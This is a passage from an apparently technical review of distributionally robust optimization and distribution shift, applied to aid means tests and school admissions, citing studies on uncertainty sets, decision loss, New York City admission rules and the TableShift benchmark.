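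A Wasserstein ball can include unfamiliar applicants (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026, *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*), but it needs a distance between households, which means deciding how many extra children count as much as a tin roof. A common solution is to divide each trait by its standard deviation. If half the households have tin roofs, the standard deviation is 0.5, so gaining a tin roof counts as 2 units. If the number of children has a standard deviation of 2, an extra child counts as 0.5 units, so a tin roof counts as much as four extra children. If only 5% of households have tin roofs, it counts as much as about nine. The distance therefore depends on how common tin roofs were in the source population, and that may change.

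The analyst could use the model's own weights instead. In the World Bank's sample formula, piped water would then count for nearly four times as much as electric light. But if distance is the difference in predicted consumption, the distance between a farm family and a city family with the same prediction is zero, even if the source data contain no farm families. Neither scale is based on evidence about how applicant pools change.

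### Groups, intersections and the shape of the set

Naming the groups whose shares may change removes the need to choose a distance between distributions, but groups can't be defined by unrecorded traits, and it is easy to leave out combinations of recorded ones. Suppose young men, young women, older men and older women each make up a quarter of a pool. A model misclassifies 10% of the young men and older women, and 30% of the young women and older men. Its error is 20% in each age group and 20% for each sex, so checking age and sex separately doesn't reveal these differences. A campaign that attracts mainly young women would still push the overall error towards 30%.

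Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, found a pattern of this kind in a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race. Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024. Li and colleagues therefore fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from chosen traits. They then average the predicted losses over the share α of people for whom those losses are highest, and correct for the second model's errors. In data on 4,788 patients, the loss among the worst 5% was up to six times the average for all four types of model they tried. The method finds combinations with high loss without anyone specifying them in advance, but someone still has to choose α and the traits.

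Choosing what may shift can matter more than choosing the radius. Doubling the radius of the earlier Kullback–Leibler ball raises the worst-case error from 20% to about 23% if only region can shift, whereas letting outcomes shift as well raises it to 41%. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) combines the two decisions. An expert specifies which parts of the population may shift, such as the age mix between countries, and the method keeps only the pools in a divergence ball that fit this description.

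Papagoudis and Boskos refine Wasserstein balls in a similar way, giving each region of the data its own budget for movement. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants and a total budget of 10, the adversary could move 50 people who were 0.1 from the cut-off and 25 who were 0.2 from it. Suppose the first group lives on the coast and the second inland, where the planner expects records to change more. With a budget of 2 for the coast and 8 for inland, the adversary can move only 20 people on the coast and 40 inland, and the worst-case error falls from 21.5% to 20%. However, the planner must now choose two budgets instead of one, and Papagoudis and Boskos give no finite-sample guarantee for them.

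### The price of a larger set

An uncertainty set that is too small misses the shift, while one that is too large reduces accuracy in ordinary years. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) describes this trade-off for the radius. The rival model, which misjudges 15% of applicants in both regions, is better than the original only when more than 25% of the pool is rural. A planner who guards against a rural share of 22% therefore keeps the original, and misjudges 20% of applicants if the pool becomes half rural. A planner who guards against 40% or 60% adopts the rival, and misjudges 150 people instead of 140 if the pool does not change.

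With only two candidate models, the planner therefore needs to know only whether to plan for a radius above or below 25%. More candidates would create more thresholds, although experiments on tabular data suggest that the class of model matters more than the radius.

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, compare the performance lost to robustness to an insurance premium. They calculate the best achievable worst-case result at each radius, then choose the largest radius at which that result is within a fixed margin of the best result without shift. If the pool stays the same, the actual loss is smaller than the margin. In the running example, the rival model's worst-case error is 15% for any rural share, so a margin of one percentage point is enough to cover every possible regional mix.

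They also tested what happens if the radius is wrong. In simulations with 2,500 training records, a decision rule trained for a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.2 had a slightly better worst-case result than an ordinary rule at every test radius from 0.02 to 0.4. But the test shifts also came from Kullback–Leibler balls, so the simulations tested errors in the size of the shift and not in its shape.

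### Learning the size from past rounds

A programme can measure how much its applicant pool has changed in the past and assume that the next change will be similar. Blanchet, Si and colleagues illustrate this with rules for deciding which letter, if any, to send each voter before an election, using data on 180,002 Michigan voters in 101 cities. They estimated the uncertainty set's radius from differences between cities and tested the rules on one city at a time, after training on the other 100. They had to group years of birth because a year that occurred in one city but not in another would have made the divergence infinite.

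To measure changes in X alone, a programme needs only the application forms, including those of rejected applicants. Most annual programmes could keep these, but they have few rounds. If past and future yearly changes are equally likely to come in any order, the next change has a T/(T + 1) chance of being no larger than the largest of T past changes. With five rounds, there are four changes and the chance is 80%. A 95% chance requires 19 changes, or 20 annual rounds. Even 20 rounds in which the rural share stayed between 17% and 23% would be a poor guide to the year when the agency first sends staff to remote villages.

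Chance differences between pools also inflate the estimates. With 1,000 applicants a year in 100 equally common categories, two pools drawn from the same population have an average chi-squared divergence of about 2 · 99/1,000, or 0.2. That is more than a third of the 0.5625 for the move to a half-rural pool.

Another option is to hold out a recent year, train on older rounds with several radii, and keep the radius with the lowest error in that year. This requires outcomes, which arrive late. In its tenth annual round, a scholarship fund for four-year degrees has graduation results for six rounds at most, and only for the students it selected. Each held-out year also tests only one shift. If the rural share fell that year, ordinary training would probably have the lowest error, and the analyst would choose a radius of zero.

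Aid programmes can more easily hold out regions, because one national consumption survey may cover dozens of districts, and each can serve as the test district once. The results are most useful for expansion into a new district. They are less informative about change over time, because the differences between two districts in the same year may not resemble the changes within one district after a drought.

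Recorded traits can also help the analyst choose α. Li and colleagues suggest setting it to the population share of a group that the analyst already wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of all patients, so they set α to 5%, which also protects any other group of that size.

A planner could use the same idea for hidden traits by temporarily ignoring one that she has recorded. Without region, she would put the model's error at 14% for everyone. With region, she sees error rates of 10% and 30%, which differ from 14% by up to 16 percentage points. For an unrecorded trait as informative as region, she would set δ, the limit on how much a hidden factor can change the expected loss, to 16 points, or to 8 if the trait were half as informative. An annual programme can do this because it needs only one round with outcomes. The risk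 is that the missing trait, such as money from a relative abroad, matters more than anything on the form.

### Calibration methods from 2026

Some newer methods use held-out outcomes to correct the set. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start with a model that predicts a distribution of outcomes for each person, then check where the true outcomes fall in these distributions. If the model is right, half of farmers have consumption below the predicted median. If half are below the predicted 20th percentile instead, the method makes that percentile the new median and adjusts the distance to match. A smaller ball around the corrected centre may then contain the true distribution.

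A test of the method used records of power cuts in Indianapolis from 2014 to 2024, with a new decision every month. For most of the period, the method's decisions were closer to those of a planner with perfect foresight than decisions based on an ordinary Wasserstein ball were, whether or not the researchers kept retraining the prediction model. Each month's radius depended on the previous 12 months. A programme with one round a year would need 12 years to collect as many decisions, and would wait much longer than an electricity company for each outcome. The theory also assumes that the calibration records come from the population that the decision will affect, and the valid radius shrinks as these records accumulate. The method can therefore correct for a conditional shift only after the shift appears in recorded outcomes.

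Guo's method predicts the centre and radius of a Wasserstein ball, then adds a safety margin based on how far the predicted radius fell short in past tasks. Each task is a complete decision problem whose true distribution the analyst can find out afterwards, at least approximately. As with the yearly changes, a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 past tasks, because with fewer the formula gives an infinite radius.

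The guarantee also requires the new task to resemble the old ones. Guo simulated 1,000 investment tasks in each of four conditions and used an approximate distance to measure how often the ball contained the true distribution. The target was 95%.

| Centre of the ball | Familiar conditions | Unseen low range | Unseen high range | Wrong type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 68.9% |
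| Learned prediction | 94.7% | 91.0% | 76.2% | 19.4% |

The learned centre did worst in unfamiliar conditions, where a programme would most want protection. Better coverage also did not guarantee better decisions. In a simulated problem about how much stock to order, the calibrated ball contained the true distribution in 95.5% of tasks and a simpler ball in 91.1%, but the simpler ball led to little more than half as much avoidable loss. In another test, an adaptive version took 123 time steps to recover from an abrupt change, which would be 123 years for a programme with one selection round a year.

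*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the radius from current conditions, using 2,054 days of returns on 20 American shares. On the 515 test days, the set contained the outcome about 76% of the time, against a target of 90%. The portfolio earned 26.3% a year, slightly less than the 27.5% from a fixed radius, though with a smaller radius on average. The learned radius brought no clear gain in performance even with that much data, and an annual programme will have perhaps ten or twenty rounds to learn from.

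### The smallest shift that breaks a tolerance

A programme can avoid choosing a size for the uncertainty set by deciding what error rate would be unacceptable and then finding the smallest shift that would cause it. If the limit is 18% and only the regional mix can change, the planner solves 10% + 20% · r = 18% for the rural share r and gets 40%. Outreach staff may have a good idea whether more than 40% of applicants could be rural. Once applications close, the planner can count the rural applicants before anyone receives a grant.

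Namkoong and colleagues call the smallest such shift the stability of the system. For a tolerance y it is

I(y) = min { KL(Q, P) : E_Q[loss] ≥ y }

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The dual form needs a search over only one number:

I(y) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − log E_P[exp(λ · loss)] }

With a tolerance of 18%, if only the regional mix of applicants can shift, the best λ is about 4.9 and the stability is 0.105. If outcomes can shift too, the stability falls to 0.006, because a slight rise in the number of misjudged applicants within each region is enough to reach the tolerance. The analyst must therefore still decide what can shift.

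Namkoong and colleagues compare the idea to research on smoking. The finding that smoking causes lung cancer was credible because only an unrealistic amount of hidden confounding could have explained it away. Li and colleagues use the size of a subpopulation instead of a divergence. Their certificate α* is the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is acceptable, which in the example is 0.5. A lower α* means the model also works for smaller groups.

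A related measure in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers corrupted data as well as changes in the mix of people. Another, the s-value of Gupta and Rothenhäusler, is described in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) and measures how easily a shift could change the sign of an estimated weight. It equals exp(−KL) for the smallest shift that brings the weight to zero, so a value near 1 means that a small shift is enough. Suppose that owning livestock goes with 0.3 more log consumption in the countryside and 0.1 less in the city, and is equally common in both. The pooled weight is −0.02 when 20% of the pool is rural and reaches zero at 25%, which gives an s-value of 0.993.

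Namkoong and colleagues tested their measure on survey data about low-income Americans. They imagined an analyst in 2015 using 396 traits to predict whether a person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. They let only a short list of core traits, such as working hours and employment, shift.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
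| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

The boosted trees had the lowest error and the lowest stability. Their performance fell substantially in the following years, up to 2018, while the other two models stayed steady. They had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a great deal. These figures used an error tolerance of 44%, which few programmes would accept, but the boosted trees were also the least stable at tolerances from 28% to 50%. Stability was less useful for comparing the other two models, which did about equally well in later years despite their different stability scores.

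Li and colleagues found a similar result with four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images taken up to 2013, one model had the lowest average loss, but another did best on the worst subpopulations. This second model was the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, with 56% accuracy overall and 38% in Africa, compared with 51% to 53% and 31% to 33% for the others. These are only two data sets, but in both the worst-case measure revealed a risk that average accuracy did not.

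The reverse approach can also include conditional shift. If the rural error stays at 30%, the 18% limit corresponds to these combinations:

| Rural share of the pool | Urban error that brings the average to 18% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% |
| 30% | 12.9% |
| 40% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 6.0% |

The planner can observe the first column when applications close. Observing the second requires outcome data, so a small check survey of urban households may be worth its cost if the rural share is near 30%. The table doesn't show how likely each combination is, which is one reason some statisticians model change as many small random shifts instead of looking for the worst shift.

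### Whose errors count

The choice of uncertainty set can move mistakes from one group to another. If the planner adopts the rival model to guard against a larger rural share, but the applicant pool stays the same, the number of misjudged rural applicants falls from 60 to 30 and the number of misjudged urban applicants rises from 80 to 120. This differs from insurance, where the buyer is the one covered, because urban families bear the extra mistakes while rural families get the protection.

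Li and colleagues connect their measure to John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that does most for the worst-off group. But the worst-off in their measure are the people with the highest prediction loss, who need not be poor. A proxy means test tends to predict too little consumption for the richest households, so a robust version trained on squared error might give much of its weight to correcting predictions for the rich. The choice of loss may matter as much as the choice of uncertainty set, and an aid programme that aims to help the poor could count only the poor families whom the model wrongly rejects.

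There is also disagreement about what counts as poor performance. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient groups, points out that the worst case is hard to define because the best achievable performance differs between groups. Group DRO can subtract each group's lowest achievable loss, but doing so is a value judgement. If no model can get the rural error rate below 25%, for example, a rural rate of 30% counts as only 5 points too high. This seems a fairer way to judge the model than to measure the harm to rural families who lose their grants.

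An analyst who accepts a software default for α settles these questions without anyone noticing. Field staff are better placed to judge which districts may apply next, and the analyst can calculate what follows from each set. But a body that answers to both groups, such as a ministry or a fund's board, should decide how many extra urban mistakes to accept for fewer rural ones, preferably after hearing from applicants. Such a body has a reason to prefer a small set, because it can then announce a lower worst-case error. For the same model and data, that error is 15% with α = 0.8, 20% with α = 0.4 and 30% with α = 0.2. If the body has to publish the results for the whole range of α, rural applicants can see the 30% figure.

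## What a fixed number of places changes

The uncertainty sets described so far are used to judge a model by its average loss on individual applicants. A programme with a fixed number of places uses the scores only to rank applicants, so an error matters only if it changes who gets a place. Suppose a drought cuts every household's consumption by 10%. A proxy means test fitted before the drought now overestimates consumption for every household, but the ranking stays the same, and a programme with 1,000 places picks the same 1,000 households. A much smaller error in one household's score can make it lose its grant if it is near the cut-off.

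Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, measured whether more accurate predictions led to better selection. They used 13,092 applications to an American master's programme in public policy and predicted grades in two first-semester courses, with and without scores from the GRE, a standardised test. Adding the scores raised the share of variation in grades that the model explained (R²) from 18% to 35%. But when they simulated admitting the top 20% under each model, the average grade of the class rose only from 3.58 to 3.63 on a four-point scale. The two models led to different decisions for 13% of applicants, most of whom were near the cut-off and had similar prospects.

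If predictions and grades are jointly normal, the gain from the better model is

σ · (ρ₁ − ρ₀) · φ(z)/p

where σ is the standard deviation of grades, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between each model's predictions and the grades, p is the share of applicants admitted, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. Each correlation is the square root of R², so it rises only from 0.43 to 0.59. The factor φ(z)/p is 1.4 when the programme admits 20% and 2.1 when it admits 5%, so accuracy matters about one and a half times as much at the more selective rate. The formula also works in reverse. A shift that halved the better model's R² would lower this programme's class average by only about 0.05 points, if grades stayed as spread out as before. Only 2,159 of the applicants had enrolled, so most of the grades are estimates, but the results were similar among enrolled students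 alone.

### Decision loss

Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, replace the loss on each person with a loss on the whole choice. Let f(Z, Y) be the value of giving places to the people on list Z when the true outcomes are Y. The programme chooses Z*(Ŷ), the list that would be best if its predictions Ŷ were correct. The decision loss is the regret, meaning the value it gives up by not knowing the true outcomes:

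DL = f(Z*(Y), Y) − f(Z*(Ŷ), Y)

In the simplest case, f counts the poor households that get a place. If there are exactly as many places as poor applicants, the regret divided by the number of places is the targeting error.

Four invented pools, each with 100 applicants and 50 places, show how far decision loss and classification error can diverge:

| Pool | Misclassified | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|
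| 100 poor, all classed as not poor | 100% | 0 places |
| 50 poor and 50 not, all classed wrongly | 100% | 50 places |
| 50 poor and 50 not, in the right order but all classed as not poor | 50% | 0 places |
| 50 poor and 50 not, 10 of each classed wrongly | 20% | 10 places |

In the first pool the model is wrong about every applicant, but every place still goes to a poor household because only poor households applied. The worst pools for allocation contain both poor households that look well off and better-off households that look poor, because the better-off households can then take places from the poor ones.

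Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency room that has enough of a treatment for only some of its patients. One type of patient has outcomes that are very hard to predict but almost never needs the treatment. The other type is easier to predict, but some of these patients need the treatment much more than others. An adversary who wants to maximise prediction error fills the room with the first type. This does little harm, because hardly anyone needs the treatment and any choice of whom to treat is about equally good. A room full of the second type is worse for allocation, even though the model predicts each patient's outcome more accurately.

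### Shifts within and between cohorts

Decision loss also depends on who applies at the same time. Suppose a programme has two rounds, each with 100 applicants and 50 places, and its model is no better than chance. If half of the applicants in each round are poor, about 25 places per round go to people who are not poor. If all the poor apply in the first round and everyone else applies in the second, the decision loss is zero in both rounds. The 200 applicants are the same in both cases, so an uncertainty set that describes only their overall mix does not distinguish between the two cases.

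Ren and colleagues therefore use a set with two levels. A cohort is a group of people who compete for the same places, such as the patients who arrive on one day. The adversary may change how often each kind of cohort occurs, within one divergence ball, and may change the mix of people within each cohort, within another. Given the kind of cohort, its members are independent draws. The worst case is

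max over Q of Σ Q(j) · E[DL of n people drawn from Qⱼ]

where Q(j) is the new probability of cohort j and Qⱼ is the new distribution of people within it. Since the probabilities Q(j) are never negative, the analyst can find the worst Qⱼ for each cohort separately and then choose the worst Q(j). That last step is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

Finding each Qⱼ is much harder, because expected regret is nonlinear in the population shares, whereas ordinary expected loss is linear. If two people compete for one place and the model always ranks a better-off applicant above a poor one, the regret is 1 when the cohort contains one of each and 0 otherwise. With a share p of poor people and a share s of better-off people, the expected regret is 2ps, which is greatest when the shares are equal and zero when either type is missing. With n people, the expected regret is a polynomial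 of degree n, which can have many peaks, so a search may stop at one that is not the highest.

Ren and colleagues avoid this by scaling the loss so that it never exceeds 1 and then subtracting 1. In the two-person example, the loss becomes −1 when both people are of the same type and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is −(p² + s²). Because p + s = 1, this equals 2ps − 1, and the worst mix is the same as before. But now no second derivative is positive, so extra weight on one type never makes further weight on either type more valuable. This property, called DR-submodularity, allows approximate solutions with a guarantee.

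The algorithm, a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, starts from the observed mix of people and draws thousands of sample cohorts to estimate whose presence raises the decision loss. It then finds the permitted distribution that gives those people the most weight, moves part of the way towards it and repeats the process.

General theory guarantees that this type of algorithm reaches at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the maximum. If a programme finds a worst-case loss of 10%, the true worst case could therefore be as high as about 27%. The algorithm did much better in tests with cohorts of eight people, which are small enough for a conventional solver to handle. Across combinations of task, training method and loss, 87% of the results reached more than 80% of the solver's value, and all reached more than 60%. The method still tends to understate the worst-case loss, so its result is not an upper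 limit on the harm.

### Results on census data

The main experiments used American census data, with each of the 50 states as a cohort. Ren and colleagues trained 300 models to predict whether people had a job, whether they earned more than $50,000, or how much they earned. In simulated groups of 40, a decision-maker then had to give limited help to the people most likely to be out of work or on a low income.

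They searched for the worst distribution under several kinds of loss. Three were ordinary measures of prediction error: misclassification, log loss and squared error. The other four depended on the allocation:

- the number of people in need who missed out when everyone cost the same to help;
- the same number when the cost rose with years of education, so that a budget went further among less educated people;
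- inequality between racial groups in the share of people in need who got help;
- the welfare lost by giving money to the wrong people, when an extra dollar was worth more to the poor.

They then measured every loss under every worst-case distribution. For models of whether people earned more than $50,000, when everyone cost the same to help, the distribution that was worst for misclassification produced on average only 14% of the greatest allocation loss they found. At that rate, if ten places were misdirected in the worst pool for allocation, a stress test based on accuracy would reveal only one or two. The allocation losses also had different worst cases, so changing what each person costs to help can change which shift would harm a programme most.

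In one state's employment data, the worst-case distribution for log loss gave the most weight to people about whom the model was confidently wrong. The worst-case distribution for racial inequality instead gave high weight to unemployed non-white people whom the model correctly identified, and to employed white people whom it wrongly classed as unemployed. Places then went to non-white people who were unemployed and to white people who had jobs, which made the gap between groups large.

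Some gap is inevitable because each distribution is chosen to be the worst for its own loss, so the useful finding is how large the gap can be. The adversary could also select people by their outcomes, as in the joint sets described earlier, so these distributions may be less plausible than a change in who applies. Ren and colleagues used the search to evaluate existing models and did not train new ones to withstand the shifts it found.

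### When admission itself is the outcome

A fixed number of places causes a different problem when Y is whether the applicant gets in. Suppose a school with 100 places admits students with top grades first and draws lots if there are too many. If 80 such students apply one year and 200 the next, their chance of admission falls from 100% to 50%, although the rule is the same and only the mix of applicants has shifted. For a model that predicts admission, the covariate shift has caused a conditional shift.

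A student's chance of graduating need not depend on who else applies. If 90% of students with top grades would graduate, that can remain true however many of them apply. Ranking applicants by their true chance of graduating therefore stays optimal under a pure covariate shift, as explained in the section on known pools. There are exceptions, for example when a school grades on a curve and stronger classmates lower a student's marks. The same change in the pool poses different risks for a fund trying to select graduates and a website used to predict pupils' chances of an offer.

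Dong and colleagues analyse admission with choice functions, a tool from economics that takes a whole pool of applicants and returns the list of those admitted. They assume the programme has q places and fills them all if enough people apply. They describe each rule by two numbers.

The first is instability, the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one more person applies. If a school admits the q students with the highest marks, a strong newcomer displaces one student, so the instability is 1. It can be higher when a programme wants certain combinations of people. Dong and colleagues imagine a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but is short of cellists, so it gives its remaining places to bassists. If another cellist applies, the department admits her and a violinist it would have rejected, and two bassists lose their places,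 so the results of three existing applicants change. If the department formed quartets, seven results could change.

The second is variability. For rules with an instability of 1, it is the number of different admitted students who could lose their place, depending on who the newcomer is. Under a single ranking, only the lowest-ranked admitted student can lose their place, so the variability is 1. If a school gives half its places to the best English scores and then the other half to the best maths scores, a newcomer who excels at English may displace one student and a newcomer who excels at maths another, so the variability is 2.

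Their main theorem on instability has three parts:

- A rule with a fixed number of places cannot have an instability of 0. Two separate pools of q applicants would each fill the school, but if they applied together, half of them would have to lose their places.
- The instability is exactly 1 if and only if the rule is substitutable, meaning that anyone admitted from a large pool would also get in if some of the others withdrew.
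- Instability can take any value from 1 to 2q.

The second part follows from counting places. Under a substitutable rule, a newcomer never turns another applicant's rejection into an offer. Only the newcomer can gain a place, so at most one other person can lose one. If the rule is not substitutable, some newcomer does turn another applicant's rejection into an offer. The school was already full, so someone else must lose a place, and at least two other applicants' outcomes change.

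These numbers determine which rules a score-based model can reproduce in every possible pool. A model that predicts admission whenever a score passes a fixed threshold classifies each person separately, so it can reproduce only rules with an instability of 0, which excludes every rule with a fixed number of places. If the analyst ranks the new pool by score and predicts admission for the top q, the model can reproduce any rule based on a single ranking, but no rule with higher instability or variability. More training data cannot remove this limit, though a model may still be accurate in pools similar to the one it was trained on.

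### The New York City test

Dong and colleagues tested the theory on applications to New York City high schools in 2021 and 2022. About 58,000 students took part each year, and the study covered 199 programmes with more than 100,000 applications a year. The city publishes most of its admission rules, so the researchers could apply the same rule to any pool and calculate who would get in. Their simulator, based on the 2022 rules, matched 98.8% of that year's actual decisions and 91.5% of those in 2021, when some rules differed.

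For each programme and rule, they trained a logistic regression on the simulated results for the 2021 pool. They then replaced 10% of the 2021 applicants with applicants from 2022, then 20%, and so on until the whole pool was new. The model ranked the applicants in each mixed pool and predicted admission for as many of the top-ranked as there were places. The share of applicants admitted stayed constant, so any loss of accuracy came from changes in who applied, not from tougher competition overall.

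The real rules all have an instability of 1 but differ in the number of separate rankings, or queues, they use. Educational Option programmes have one queue each for students with low, middle and high grades. Programmes in the city's Diversity in Admissions initiative give some students priority for a share of the seats, which doubles the number of queues.

| Admission rule | Queues (variability) | Loss of accuracy as the pool changed |
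|---|---|---|
| One ranking, by grades or lottery | 1 | Barely any |
| One ranking, with diversity seats | 2 | Larger |
| Educational Option | 3 | Larger still |
| Educational Option, with diversity seats | 6 | Slightly larger than with 3 queues |

The researchers also invented rules with instabilities of 0 and 5. Accuracy stayed almost constant under the rules with an instability of 0, which had no limit on places. It fell more under the rules with an instability of 5, which were meant to admit equal numbers of students with high and low grades, than under any of the real rules. As Dong and colleagues predicted, accuracy fell most where one newcomer could affect the most people.

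Accuracy also fell for the 2021 students who remained in the mixed pools. The model had trained on these students and their records had not changed, but they now faced different competitors. Under an ordinary covariate shift, the model's accuracy on them would have stayed the same. In a further test with synthetic data, accuracy under the more complex rules fell substantially even when the new pool came from the same distribution as the old one, so chance differences between cohorts can be enough to lower accuracy.

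The good result for single rankings depended on the method. In 2022 more than half of the students had the highest possible grades, so grades no longer separated them. Predictions for programmes that select on grades failed badly when the researchers used a fixed threshold, or when they replaced logistic regression with boosted trees, which often give similar students the same score. Logistic regression still worked because even a small difference in lottery number changes the score it produces. Anyone who predicts admissions should therefore rank the new pool and fill the available places instead of reusing last year's threshold. This is possible only once the applications are in, which is too late for families still deciding where to apply.

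The experiment isolates the effect of other applicants by keeping the rules fixed and choosing inputs that make prediction easy. It therefore provides little evidence about how accurate such models are in practice, where rules and preferences change too. For instance, if admissions officers at the university Lee and colleagues studied try to build a balanced class, their decisions may depend on the rest of the pool in ways that no individual score can capture.

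### Simulating the admission rule

If the rule is public, an analyst can run it on a plausible pool of applicants instead of learning it from past decisions. New York City does this in a guidance tool it introduced for the 2024–25 admissions year. According to NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer*, economists affiliated with MIT's Blueprint Labs re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times, each time with a small change to the applications. They counted how often a student with given characteristics, including the lottery number, received an offer from each programme. Families see whether the chance is high (about 99%), medium (about half of students get an offer) or low (about 1%).

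The simulation can handle several queues because it includes the other applicants. It also accounts for competition between schools, since a student who gets a place at her first choice no longer competes for her second. However, the city shows no predictions for programmes that select by audition or by their own assessment. A university that relies on essays and interviews has no written rule that a simulation could run.

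The simulated pools also stay close to last year's, so the 1,000 runs mainly capture ordinary variation and are of little use for predicting the effects of a change in how families apply. CBS News reported that the city removed its limit of 12 choices in the same year it introduced the tool. The tool may itself change the pool, as NYC Public Schools acknowledges. It can also be wrong. Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch* (2024) reports that the city postponed its deadline because of an error that affected only two schools, and that families said the error could have affected how they ranked other schools.

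In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when many families follow such advice. In the simulation, every eligible student from certain middle schools received recommendations for good nearby programmes where their predicted chance of admission was high. As more students followed the advice, acceptance rates fell sharply, even among students whose original chance was at least 99%. Students with few good schools nearby suffered most, because they were all recommended the same few programmes.

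To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues limit how many students receive a recommendation for each programme. They start from last year's applications, assume that a fixed share of students will put a recommended programme first, and run the match. If too many students with a high predicted chance of admission to a programme miss out on a place, they lower its limit and run the match again. They then spread the permitted recommendations across as many students as possible. The limits could be too loose if more families follow the advice than assumed.

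The researchers tested the method in a randomised trial in 2025–26, with limits meant to keep acceptance rates for these students at 95% or more. Of the 444 applicants who received recommendations, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme. In a control group of 822, 10.5% applied to a programme that the method would have recommended to them. In the treatment group, 5.6% got a place at such a programme, compared with 3.3% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). No recommended programme rejected an applicant who had received the recommendation. But only about 73 students in the treatment group applied to one, probably too few to crowd many programmes even without limits. The trial is therefore better evidence that families respond to advice than that the limits work.

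## Benchmark experiments on tabular data

Benchmarks that compare robust with ordinary training use public tabular data (rows and columns, typically with one row per person), the same form as most application records. They usually count mistakes about individual people and leave out the limit on places in a programme.

### TableShift

Gardner and colleagues released the TableShift benchmark in 2023. It has 15 tasks, each with a yes-or-no outcome and one characteristic that separates the source from the target. In the food-stamp task, for example, models learn from households in some regions of the United States and are tested on households elsewhere. The researchers compared 19 methods, including boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees), neural networks and several forms of DRO. For each method, they tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one most accurate on held-out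 source data. No method used any data from the target.

The best-tuned boosted trees lost accuracy in all of these tasks:

| Outcome to predict | What separates source from target | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Household with a child receives food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability | 14.5 |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | 11.2 |
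| Adult is unemployed | Level of education | 1.3 |

The largest loss in the benchmark was 34 points, for a model that predicted whether pupils at other schools would answer their next question correctly. Losses varied so widely that a programme can't use a typical figure for its own planning. The college task is also only loosely relevant to a scholarship fund, because it predicts completion rates for whole colleges rather than individual students.

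Methods that were more accurate in the source also tended to be more accurate in the target, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. This may be partly because some outcomes are easier to predict everywhere. No method consistently beat boosted trees. The robust methods tended to have smaller gaps between source and target, but mainly because they were less accurate in the source. For example, if an ordinary model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and a robust model's falls from 77% to 75%, the robust model has the smaller gap but makes just as many mistakes about the new applicants.

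Accuracy fell most where the share of people with the outcome had changed most. Methods designed for label shift did not solve the problem and often lowered accuracy in both populations. The share of people with the outcome can change through a covariate shift or a conditional shift, which need different remedies.

### Splitting a loss of performance into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to tell the two kinds of shift apart once some outcomes from the target are available. Let rₛ(x) and rₜ(x) be a model's expected loss on people with characteristics x in the source and in the target. A pure covariate shift leaves the two equal. An analyst can compare them only for kinds of people who occur in both populations, so Cai and colleagues define a shared mix h, which gives the most weight to kinds that are common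 in both:

h(x) ∝ pₛ(x) · pₜ(x) / [pₛ(x) + pₜ(x)]

Let Eₛ, Eₜ and Eₕ be averages over the source, target and shared mixes. Adding and subtracting Eₕ[rₛ] and Eₕ[rₜ] splits the change in the model's risk into three parts:

Eₜ[rₜ] − Eₛ[rₛ] = (Eₕ[rₛ] − Eₛ[rₛ]) + Eₕ[rₜ − rₛ] + (Eₜ[rₜ] − Eₕ[rₜ])

The middle part keeps the mix of people fixed and changes how Y depends on X, so it measures the effect of conditional shift. The other two parts change only the mix.

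To estimate the averages over h, the analyst can use the same classifier g as in importance weighting. With pools of equal size, the analyst weights each source record by g(x), the probability that a person with covariates x is new, and each target record by 1 − g(x). The weighted averages of the losses then estimate Eₕ[rₛ] and Eₕ[rₜ]. Unlike density ratios, these weights never exceed 1.

In the running example, if next year's pool is half rural and the urban error also rises from 10% to 17.5%, the shared mix is 68% urban.

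| Mix of applicants | Error rates within each group | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Source (80% urban) | This year's | 14.00% |
| Shared (68% urban) | This year's | 16.34% |
| Shared (68% urban) | Next year's | 21.46% |
| Target (50% urban) | Next year's | 23.75% |

The error rises by 9.75 percentage points, of which conditional shift accounts for 5.12 and the change in mix for 4.63 (2.34 + 2.29). If most of the rise occurs between the source and the shared mix, reweighting the old records may help, because they already include the people concerned. A rise between the shared mix and the target suggests that the added error comes from people who were rare in the source, so the programme needs outcome data for them. If conditional shift accounts for most of the rise, the programme needs new outcome data more generally, or data on a trait missing from its records.

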